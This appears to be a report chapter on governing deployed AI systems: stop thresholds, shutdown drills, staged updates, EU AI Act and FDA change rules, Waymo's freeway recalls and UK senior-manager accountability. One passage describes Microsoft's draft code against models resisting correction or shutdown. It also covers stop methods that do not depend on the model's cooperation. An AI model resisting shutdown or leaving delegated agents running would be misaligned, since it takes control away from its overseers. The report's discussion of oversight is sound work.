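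Automatic suspension halts the system when a measurement crosses a threshold. Its main difficulty is false alarms. If software checks an agent once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, and each check has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, it would halt a healthy agent more than once a day, and staff would soon argue for a looser threshold. A chance of one in 100,000 would reduce that to one false halt about every 70 days, but the software would react more slowly to real faults. A bank can reduce this trade-off by setting one threshold that slows the agent down and a second that stops it.

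Suspending an AI agent at one firm may not be enough if many firms run similar agents. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's report on AI and the future of retail financial services, says that as AI moves from recommending to acting, risks shift from harm within a single firm towards system-wide harm. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes remarks about stopping trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. A single bank could not demonstrate that kind of control.

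### Current expectations for agents

British banks were ahead of their European rivals in trialling agents for customer-facing tasks by December 2025, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The FCA's November 2026 page on agentic AI responds to a market moving from experiments to deployment. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create, and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". A monthly committee meeting would not meet the real-time expectation. For stress situations, a bank could test whether its limits and stop procedure still work during a surge in payments or an outage at a supplier. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible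 even when a third party supplies the system.

The FCA has separate guidance for consumers on how to delegate authority to an agent. Customers can approve each transaction or let the agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Approving each transaction gives the customer more control at first, but a customer who gets 30 requests a day may end up as hurried as the reviewer with 27 seconds per case. With preset limits, the customer can make one careful decision instead of many hurried ones. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, also took clear limits to be the main point of the regulator's examples of good and poor practice.

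Firms seem to have reached similar conclusions in cyber security. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises FCA work with several firms on frontier AI. It lists limits on model permissions and human approval for higher-risk actions among the firms' guardrails.

A bank cannot switch off an agent that belongs to a customer, so it can only refuse the agent's instructions. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise such an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payments at all. The bank's evidence of control would be a record of instructions it declined because the agent had no valid consent.

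Some AI developers have started to specify how a model itself should respond to shutdown. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, under the draft, models would not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people, and any agents they delegate work to would also have to follow shutdown instructions. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) adds that a model would have to treat any violation of the code as a failure. This matters for agents, which might otherwise treat a finished task as a success even if they violated the code to finish it.

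The provision on secondary agents is the most useful part for a deployer, because stopping an agent does not stop work it has already handed to others. But the code is so far a statement of intent. Microsoft was not yet using it to train models in September, and planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). Even a final version would describe how a provider wants its models to behave. A bank would still have to establish that its own system stops, preferably by a method that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as withdrawing the system's access to the payment network.

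### A shutdown drill

The obvious way to show that people can stop a system is to stop it on purpose and time how long it takes. Suppose a lender's system decides roughly one application a minute. On a Tuesday afternoon, the organisers of a drill send the duty manager a simulated alert that refusals have exceeded their limit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The alert reaches the duty manager |
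| 14:11 | The manager orders the stop |
| 14:14 | An engineer cuts the system's access to the lending platform |
| 14:21 | The platform issues the last decision that was already in its queue |
| 14:40 | A loan officer opens the first diverted application |

The engineer could truthfully report a shutdown time of three minutes, but the relevant figure for applicants is the 21 minutes from the alert to the last automated decision. In a real failure, about 21 people would have received a decision in that time, and staff would have to find and recheck those cases.

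More than half of the delay, 11 minutes, came before anyone gave the order, perhaps because the manager was phoning two executives for permission. The bank could fix this by naming people who may stop the system on their own judgement, with a deputy on duty whenever it runs. It could also promise not to penalise them for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. If a supplier hosts the model, the bank should be able to cut the connection itself without waiting for the supplier's help desk.

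Whether a system stops in a "safe state", as Article 14 puts it, depends on what happens to the work it was doing. A lender can usually hold unfinished applications without much harm. A payment system needs a record of which transfers it has completed, so that nobody pays twice when it restarts. In a hospital, switching off a tool that warns of sepsis may be dangerous unless nurses immediately resume the checks that the tool replaced.

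The service that replaces the stopped system also needs enough capacity. At one application a minute, the lender receives 480 in an eight-hour day. If eight loan officers each spend seven hours on applications and need 20 minutes for each one, they can decide 168. The backlog would grow by 312 a day and reach 1,560 by the end of a working week. A drill that ends at 14:40 would not reveal this. The lender could keep its old scorecard ready for simple cases, but someone would have to maintain it and check periodically that it still predicts defaults.

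A drill on a test copy causes no disruption, but it doesn't exercise the real switches or staff. Stopping the live system during a quiet hour, or for a tenth of applications, is a reasonable compromise. At least some drills should come without warning and outside office hours, when the people who wrote the procedure are unavailable.

Drills are a poor way to estimate reliability. If a bank runs four a year and all succeed, the usual 95% upper bound on the stop procedure's failure rate is still about 53%, since (1 − 0.53)^4 is about 0.05. Drills are useful mostly because they expose faults, such as an expired password or a deputy who has left the bank. An examiner may learn more from a drill that went badly, with proof that the bank fixed the fault and repeated the drill, than from a series of perfect results.

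The record should include the failures, the times, the person who gave the order, the last automated decision and the cases that staff had to redo. The engineers also need to save the system's logs before they restart anything, because a restart can erase what an investigator would need. After a real stop, the firm may also have to report to an authority.

Restarting a system should require a stricter procedure than stopping it. One person should be able to stop the system on a suspicion, but its return should be approved by someone outside the team under pressure to restore the service. The approver needs to know what caused the alert and what the engineers changed. If the engineers replaced the model or rewrote its prompt, the bank also needs a new baseline for its monitoring.

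## Updates, faults and incident reports

Routine updates call for a new baseline too, but an update rarely makes all the old evidence worthless.

Suppose a lender has checked 100,000 decisions by version 4 of its credit model and found none that caused harm. By the rule of three, the rate of harm is probably below 0.003%. The lender then retrains the model. If it discards the old evidence and finds no harm in 2,000 decisions by version 5, the upper bound on the rate becomes 0.15%, fifty times higher.

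The lender can keep much of the old evidence by running both versions on the same recent applications. Version 5 can add harm only where its decision differs from version 4's, so:

harm rate of version 5 ≤ harm rate of version 4 + share of decisions that changed

If the old and new versions of a system differ on 400 of 10,000 applications, the old evidence still covers the other 9,600, and reviewers can read all 400. This works well for a scorecard, but a language model rarely writes the same letter twice, so the bank would have to compare the letters' content, such as the fee or the reason for a refusal, instead of their wording.

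Small changes also add up. Twelve monthly updates that each change 1% of decisions could leave up to 12% of decisions different from those of the version the committee approved. So, as with monthly monitoring, the lender should also keep an older baseline, in this case the last version it tested fully.

### Staged release and rollback

Most organisations that update AI systems carefully do it in stages. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), based on workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies, recommends setting a threshold for each stage in advance. It treats these thresholds as provisional and gives the most weight to evidence from after deployment, because many systems that impress in a demonstration prove impractical to operate. Its advice is about whole projects, but the same method suits a single update.

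For a lender with 10,000 applications a month, it could look like this (the limits are invented):

| Stage | What the lender does | What sends version 5 back | What the stage cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Version 5 scores every application, but version 4 decides | The versions disagree on more than 5% of cases, or reviewers mostly side with version 4 | How staff and customers respond to version 5 |
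| Small share | Version 5 decides a random 5% of applications | Reviewers find 16 or more wrong decisions in 500 | Rare harms and loan defaults |
| Larger share | Version 5 decides 25%, then 50% | A breach of the overall limit or of a limit for one age group | Loan defaults |
| Promotion | Version 5 decides 95%, and version 4 keeps a random 5% | More defaults than version 4 among loans of the same age | Harm that affects both versions equally |

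Shadow running is safe because nobody acts on the new version's output. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the applicants that only version 5 accepts would repay their loans. It is also awkward for agents, because the bank has to block a shadow agent's payments so that customers do not pay twice, and the agent then never receives the confirmation it needs for its next step.

Version 5 can first harm people when it starts handling the small share of decisions. Suppose version 4 gets 2% of decisions wrong and version 5 gets 4% wrong. If version 5 handles a 5% share, or 500 decisions a month, it would make about 10 more errors a month than version 4 would. Switching everyone at once would add about 200. If the lender rejects version 5 at 16 or more errors in the month, it would catch this doubling about 85% of the time and wrongly reject a version as good as version 4 about 5% of the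 time. A 1% share would be too small to detect the doubling reliably.

The software should choose the 5% at random, since a good result among long-standing customers may not hold for new ones.

Returning to the old version, or rollback, is simple only if the lender kept everything that version needs, including its prompt, documents, filters and data format. A deployer that rents its model also needs the supplier to keep offering the old one. A rollback changes only future decisions, so the lender still has to use its logs to find the people version 5 turned down and reconsider their applications. Like a shutdown, all these steps are worth rehearsing before there is a fault.

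### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Lawmakers also have to decide when a changed system needs fresh approval. In the EU AI Act, a conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. Under Article 3(23), a change made after a system reaches the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

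Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider never sells the modified version and the current deployer keeps using it. For systems that continue to learn in use, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The definition of "substantial modification" appears to similarly exempt planned updates to systems that do not learn in use.

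*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a case that is hard to classify. A hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease then brings in many more older patients than the developers had planned for. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also adds fairness constraints and a feature that explains how a patient's priority would differ if, say, the patient were older. Meanwhile, the hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations have become useless to them.

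A modification can be substantial under Article 3(23) even if accuracy stays stable, because the high-risk requirements also cover data, transparency and human oversight. If the provider never planned the retraining or the new explanations, and the explanations now mislead the clinicians who are supposed to oversee the system, there is a good case that the modification is substantial. If the hospital's own changes were substantial in themselves, the hospital could take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

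Under Ferrario's stricter test, a system remains the same only if its function, the requirements that define proper working, and the degree to which it meets them all stay the same. The triage system would probably count as a new system under this test, unless the provider had settled the changes in advance. The test makes the reasons for a decision easier to inspect, but a provider that substantially improved a system's accuracy might also have to call the result a new system, which seems a poor incentive. Ferrario offers the test as a conceptual aid, not a validated compliance procedure.

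The provider in this example has also licensed the system to twelve hospitals. Ferrario argues that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding when two copies count as the same system at a given moment. If each hospital's engineers have changed their own copy, a clean record at one hospital is weak evidence about the other eleven, though a fault at one is still a good reason to check all twelve.

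### Change plans agreed with the FDA

American device law lets a maker settle some of these questions before they arise. Since December 2022 the FDA has had express authority to approve a predetermined change control plan as part of its review of a device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, with criteria for passing
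- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

If a change is in the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it without a new application. If it fails the tests, the maker has to keep the old version or try again. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on modifications to AI medical software describes a hypothetical intensive care monitor that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on data from real use to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the retrained version achieves this under the agreed protocol, the maker can release it. If the maker then finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker has to go back to the FDA before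 marketing it for that use, because prediction was not in the plan.

An update plan that only promises to "maintain sensitivity" leaves room to argue about whether a retrained version passes, so the maker's criteria need to be precise. Suppose the protocol requires the 95% confidence interval for the share of emergencies the monitor catches to start at 92% or higher. A retrained version that catches 380 of 400 emergencies passes, because its interval runs from about 92.4% to 96.7%. One that catches 95 of 100 has the same observed rate but fails, because its interval starts at about 89%.

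The American and European approaches both reward planning but differ in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews the plan and can refuse it. In Europe, the provider of most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a lender that builds its own model also judges which future changes it has adequately foreseen. That gives it a reason to describe them broadly. An authority can challenge the judgement later, but by then the updates will already have affected customers.

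### Corrective action and the reporting clock

Some faults get through every stage of a release. If a provider has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the EU AI Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct the system, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and to tell the distributors and, where relevant, the deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

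Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. The deadlines depend on the harm.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| A death | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement (roughly, a breach that harms people in several member states) | 2 days after awareness |
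| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after awareness |

These deadlines are outer limits. In the 15-day cases, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

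The outer limit of 15 days runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a bank confirms on 1 March that a vendor's scoring system has been declining applicants because of their ethnic origin. It tells the vendor on 4 March, and on 9 March the vendor finds that a recent update is the likely cause. The vendor must report that day. If it had found no cause, the outer limit would be 16 March counting from the bank's awareness, or 19 March counting from the vendor's. The earlier date is the cautious choice, and a contract requiring the bank to pass on incidents within a day would remove most of the difference.

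The reporting deadline runs from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, which benefits providers that do not look for incidents. A vendor that never compares refusal rates between groups, for example, may never become aware of a problem to report. The duty to report therefore depends on the duty to monitor under Article 72.

Rollback also needs care. Article 20 requires prompt correction, but Article 73 forbids the provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. A practical way to satisfy both is to save a complete copy of the faulty version and its logs before taking it out of service.

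The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, with a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November. The definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes "indirectly", which under the draft covers a system that misreads a scan and so leads a doctor to harm a patient. The draft is not binding, so providers should treat its interpretations as provisional.

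As with Article 72, authorities can probably enforce little of Article 73 before December 2027. Article 20 is among the postponed duties. Where other EU law already requires equivalent reports, as it does for medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights obligations. California's SB 53 separately requires developers of frontier models to report incidents.

Incident reporting can miss near misses. If a system does something dangerous and nobody gets hurt, the provider may have to correct it under Article 20 but may have no serious incident to report. Near misses were most of the evidence in the best-documented loss of permission in 2026, which concerned driverless taxis in California.

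### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Its cars soon had trouble with roadworks. Waymo described the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
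| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, covering 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | All cars capable of driverless operation receive new software; freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involving closed lanes |
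| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

In the filing, Waymo attributed the May entries to software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, change the priorities and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that freeway rides returned gradually from late July, a month after the date in the filing. The two dates may refer to different stages of the return.

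On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that the freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where construction crews were present. A DMV spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events.

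The figures for October and early November come from the new recall documents, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a lasting fix for the closed-lane problem. The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from it. Waymo finished the software update for this recall on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

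Waymo says that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries and that it puts safety first in its decisions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority, and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The pause was a real exercise of control, since the company could stop freeway rides across its entire fleet while its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

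After thirteen entries in the spring and eleven incidents in the autumn, it is harder to accept that the events were "isolated". The three incidents on 9 November are the most troubling because they came four days after Burlingame, when the company had good reason to watch for closures. A limit set in advance, such as suspending freeway driving in a region after two entries in a month, would probably have stopped the cars earlier.

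An earlier recall raises similar doubts about whether fixes work. In December 2025 Waymo reported that some cars had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected car had received the updated software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Counting repaired cars is a good measure of success when a carmaker replaces cracked brake hoses, but for software it shows only that the update is installed.

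### Why the average did not settle it

Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (both figures are from Sataua's report). An independent study of roughly 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

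Such an average can hide a dangerous condition if the condition is rare. Suppose one mile in 1,000 runs past a closed freeway lane, and that the cars crash there at ten times the average human rate, or 40.6 times per million miles. If they crash 1.28 times per million miles everywhere else, the overall rate is:

0.999 × 1.28 + 0.001 × 40.6 ≈ 1.32

The cars would still crash about 67% less often than people do. Nobody reading that figure would guess that anything was wrong at roadworks.

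The autumn incidents did not affect the crash figures because none involved a collision. That is good news, but eleven incidents is a small sample. Even if the incidents were independent, eleven without a collision would be compatible with a collision in almost one of every four. The risk also falls on a particular group, construction workers behind lines of cones, who gain little from a low crash rate at city junctions.

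The average is weaker still as evidence because almost none of the 270 million miles were driven with the software in use in November. The count ends in June, and the last cars received the closed-lane fix on 29 June. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

One reasonable argument against the freeway ban is that it could cause more injuries than it prevents. If the cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways overall, the ban moves some passengers into more dangerous cars. To show this, Waymo would need freeway crash rates for its cars and for human drivers on the same roads. It would also need to explain why its cars could not avoid roadwork closures in the meantime, since that would keep most of the benefit. The DMV still let the cars drive on surface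 streets, where the company's figures are most relevant.

### What could restore permission

The restrictions will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timetable and wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not published a numerical standard, but the incident record indicates roughly how much evidence would be persuasive.

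Eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November is about one every five days. If a new fix did nothing and the cars drove as much as before, there would still be about a 5% chance of two weeks without an incident, so two incident-free weeks would be fair evidence of some improvement. Waymo would need about 139 incident-free days to show that the rate had fallen by at least 90%. If the three cars at Burlingame count as one event, because the same cones caused all three incidents, the two periods rise to about 19 and 185 days. Test cars with specialists on board probably cover far fewer miles than the full service did, so they would need longer still.

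Days are a crude measure, though, because a winter with few roadworks would look like a successful fix. It would be better to count the closures cars encounter and measure the share they handle correctly. By the rule of three, 15,000 closures without a wrong entry would put the failure rate below about one in 5,000.

Waymo could gather some of this evidence without waiting for roadworks. It can replay the spring and autumn incidents in simulation, and a fix that fails there is inadequate. Passing is weaker evidence, because the engineers knew about those incidents when they designed the fix. Closures they have not seen, such as ones at night, in rain or with half the cones knocked over, are a harder test. Records of road tests, like those of a supervised trial, should include what the system was about to do each time a person intervened.

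The tests should also cover new faults that an update could introduce. Waymo traced the May entries partly to software that prioritized other freeway hazards over closed lanes. An update that overcorrects could make a car brake hard for a stray cone in fast traffic. Waymo should therefore report unnecessary braking and rear-end collisions alongside wrong entries.

If the results are good, the DMV could let the cars back in stages, much as a lender phases in a new model. The cars might start on a few freeways at hours without planned closures, and carry passengers past roadworks only after handling a set number of encounters without error. The two sides would have to agree beforehand how many wrong entries, perhaps only one, would take the cars off the freeway again.

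## Who answers for the system

Waymo's June recall filing names the committee that restricted freeway driving and the board that decided on the recall, but California's ban applied to the whole company. British financial law also makes named managers personally answerable for parts of a firm's business, which increasingly include AI systems.

### The duty of responsibility

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most firms that the FCA authorises. Regulators must approve a firm's most senior executives, each of whom has a statement of responsibilities listing what they are in charge of. The firm must also certify every year that less senior staff in certain influential jobs are fit to do them. Those jobs include approving and monitoring trading algorithms, so the practice of naming people responsible for automated systems predates chatbots.

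A senior manager is not liable for every failure. Under the duty of responsibility, the FCA can act against a manager only if it establishes that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened
- the manager did not take reasonable steps, for someone in that position, to prevent the breach or stop it continuing

Parliament first passed a tougher version that would have made managers prove they acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect. The regulator therefore has to prove that a manager did not act reasonably. A manager without records is still in a weak position, because the regulator will have the customers' complaints and the manager can answer them only from memory of some meetings.

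The law does not list the reasonable steps. Under its guidance on penalties, the FCA considers what the manager knew or ought to have known, how large and complex the business was, and whether the manager delegated to suitable people and supervised them. It judges the manager by the standards of the time, without hindsight. The head of lending at a bank needs to know who checks a model and what they have found, but does not need to understand its code.

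In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised the outsourcing properly. TSB had relied partly on the sister company's assurance that it was ready. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's word that its model is fair could face similar criticism.

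WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) reports that, in the FCA's view, AI does not dilute senior managers' accountability, even when a firm outsources the system. The paper also identifies a risk of enforcement where firms do not treat AI decisions as business decisions subject to governance, and neither point depends on a special rule for AI.

### Gaps between managers

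The regime works best when one manager controls the whole activity, but control of an AI system is often divided. In the mortgage case, the chatbot gave wrong advice because it fetched a lending policy that the bank had replaced in January. The head of mortgages might own the policy, the technology chief the document store, and the chief risk officer the monitoring. Each could have done their job properly and still left the old document in place if nobody was assigned to remove it.

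Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* reports that the FCA has consulted on three ways to cover AI under the senior managers regime. The FCA could require firms to give one senior manager a prescribed responsibility for AI, require them to add AI to existing senior managers' statements of responsibilities, or give managers specific guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

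It is usually better to make the head of lending answer for the lending system than to appoint a single AI manager. An AI manager would give supervisors someone to call, but might have no power over lending targets or staffing, which affect the results as much as the model does. It is also usually better to record in writing who maintains each part of the system that the head of lending does not control. The law firm Herrington Carmichael likewise advises firms to put accountability for AI in the statements of responsibilities.

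### The record a manager would need

Suppose a lender's vendor updates its credit model in late February and refusals rise above the 25% limit. The head of lending keeps this record.

| Date | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Approves the 25% limit and names a deputy | The manager set a standard before anything went wrong |
| 2 March | Receives a report that refusals have reached 27% | When the manager knew |
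| 2 March | Sends all further refusals to loan officers | The manager limited the harm while the cause was unknown |
| 9 March | Learns that the vendor's update is the likely cause | The manager had someone investigate |
| 10 March | Orders a return to the old version, and rejects a proposal to raise the limit to 30% | The manager considered alternatives and gave reasons |
| 20 April | Confirms that staff have reconsidered every application refused since the update | The manager checked that the remedy happened |

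The lender may still have broken a rule in February. If so, this record makes it hard to argue that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to stop the breach from continuing. It is weaker evidence that the manager took reasonable steps to prevent the breach, because an investigator could ask why the lender let a vendor's update reach all its applicants at once.

The same reports could also support a case against the manager. If refusals had been over the limit since December and the manager had opened three monthly reports without responding, the record would prove that the manager knew about the problem and did not act. Because the test also covers what managers ought to have known, receiving less information is a poor strategy, though some may think it safer.

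Lawyers at Ropes & Gray suggest that firms prepare a "supervisory evidence pack" with an inventory of AI uses, the allocation of responsibilities, minutes, risk assessments, test results, escalation routes and logs of corrective work. Most of this shows that the firm has a process. The corrective logs are the most persuasive for a manager's defence because they show that the process led to changes.

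### Evidence of customer outcomes

A manager can take every reasonable step inside the bank and still not know whether customers are better off. The Consumer Duty covers what happens to customers, requiring good outcomes in four areas: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. Firms must monitor those outcomes, and their boards must review an assessment of them at least once a year.

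A chatbot can do well on one outcome and badly on another. It might explain a loan's interest rate accurately but make it almost impossible for a borrower in arrears to reach a person. The accuracy figures would help the bank show that it meets the understanding outcome, but for the support outcome it would need other data, such as how many borrowers asked for a person and how many reached one.

Many firms struggled with this before they added AI. The FCA looked at how several firms monitored outcomes for vulnerable customers, meaning people whose health, life events, finances or skills put them at greater risk of harm. Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers* reports that most could not show that they monitored these outcomes effectively and acted on them. Some had no clear measurements or were unsure what a good outcome was, and some did not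 escalate problems.

A firm with good measurements may still apply them to the wrong people. The FCA's Financial Lives survey found that roughly half of UK adults have at least one characteristic of vulnerability. If a bank has marked only 3% of its customers as vulnerable, excellent results for that 3% reveal little about most of the people the FCA has in mind. An AI system that detects signs of distress in conversations could help find the others, but the bank would need to measure how many it misses and have a lawful basis for analysing such sensitive information.

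### The Mills Review on governance after launch

In January 2026 the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The resulting Mills Review came out on 6 July with seven recommendations. These are advisory, and the FCA's board and executive decide how to respond.

Mills concluded that general-purpose models need more than one-time validation, because they can drift and degrade. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* summarises the proposed alternative as more dynamic monitoring and assurance, with controls throughout a system's life. The law firm HSF Kramer says firms would need to monitor outcomes continuously, track drift and outliers, and keep evidence of how senior managers take reasonable steps. Firms would also need risk and compliance staff who understand AI well enough to challenge it.

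The review uses a five-level scale of autonomy. The first three columns below follow HSF Kramer's summary of it, and the last applies the methods in earlier sections.

| Level | Person's role | Example | Evidence a senior manager could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | AI summarises product terms on request | Sampled checks of the summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | AI compares savings products and the user refines the search | Checks that the comparison includes suitable products |
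| 3 | Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching accounts from the person's preferences | Outcomes for people who followed the plan |
| 4 | Approver | AI prepares a transfer for sign-off | The share of planted errors that approvers catch |
| 5 | Observer | AI carries out approved actions and logs them | Spending caps, alert times and shutdown drills |

At level 4, a manager can point to a person who approved each transfer. At level 5, nobody approves individual transfers, so the manager has to defend the limits, the monitoring and the speed of the response. The FCA would judge a design decision that the manager may have made a year earlier.

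According to A&O Shearman, no firm that spoke to the review argued for changing the senior managers' accountability model, although many were working out how to keep complying with it. Mills saw personal accountability as a check on a race to adopt AI, in which firms might start to treat fines as "a priced risk rather than a constraint". FCA rules support that argument because they bar firms from paying a manager's fine.

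The review also recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, and how accountability works when several firms' systems interact. This is a substantial gap, although Mills considered the framework's overall structure sound, in a passage quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May. In a survey for the review, 67% of customers worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong with AI in finance.

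### The FCA's October 2026 findings

The FCA's main response so far to requests for clarity is *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, published on 19 October 2026. The examples come from the FCA's engagement with industry, its supervisory work and its AI Lab, which includes AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. Firms volunteer for the lab, so the lab's examples probably come from better-prepared firms. The supervisory work may partly correct for this, but a collection of examples cannot show how common any practice is.

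Before publishing its examples, the FCA had promised to address questions such as how firms test models and monitor outcomes, treat vulnerable customers fairly, and explain decisions made with AI. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the examples as helping firms apply existing rules in three areas. The table gives invented examples of how a lender might prepare for questions about each area.

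| Area | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers | Results for borrowers who told the chatbot about an illness or bereavement, and the changes the bank then made | An average satisfaction score for all customers |
| Governance and accountability | A list of AI uses with a senior manager for each, and the decisions those managers took | Minutes in which a committee "noted" an update on AI |
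| Operational resilience | A test in which staff kept lending for two days without the supplier | The supplier's promise of 99.9% availability |

Even if the supplier keeps that promise, its service could be down for almost nine hours a year. The promise also covers only whether the model responds, so the supplier could keep it even if the model gave wrong answers all year.

The findings showed clear concern about suppliers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* reported that the regulator called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether supplier-led AI activity fits their own risk frameworks. For example, a bank may decide to tolerate one wrong refusal in 100, while its vendor tests only for overall accuracy.

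Some of the harsher descriptions of the FCA's paper should be treated with caution. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reproduces a media alert saying that the paper "finds weak oversight, unclear accountability and monitoring gaps". That wording is not the FCA's, and the alert came with comments from industry. The paper's title refers to "areas for improvement", which can include weaknesses that break no rule.

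More moderate reactions took the paper as a reminder that existing duties still apply. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone argued that insurers should set different controls for each function in which they use AI, because the risks differ. An insurer that uses the same approval form for a meeting summariser and a claims system will probably scrutinise the first too much and the second too little.

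### Whether managers need clearer rules

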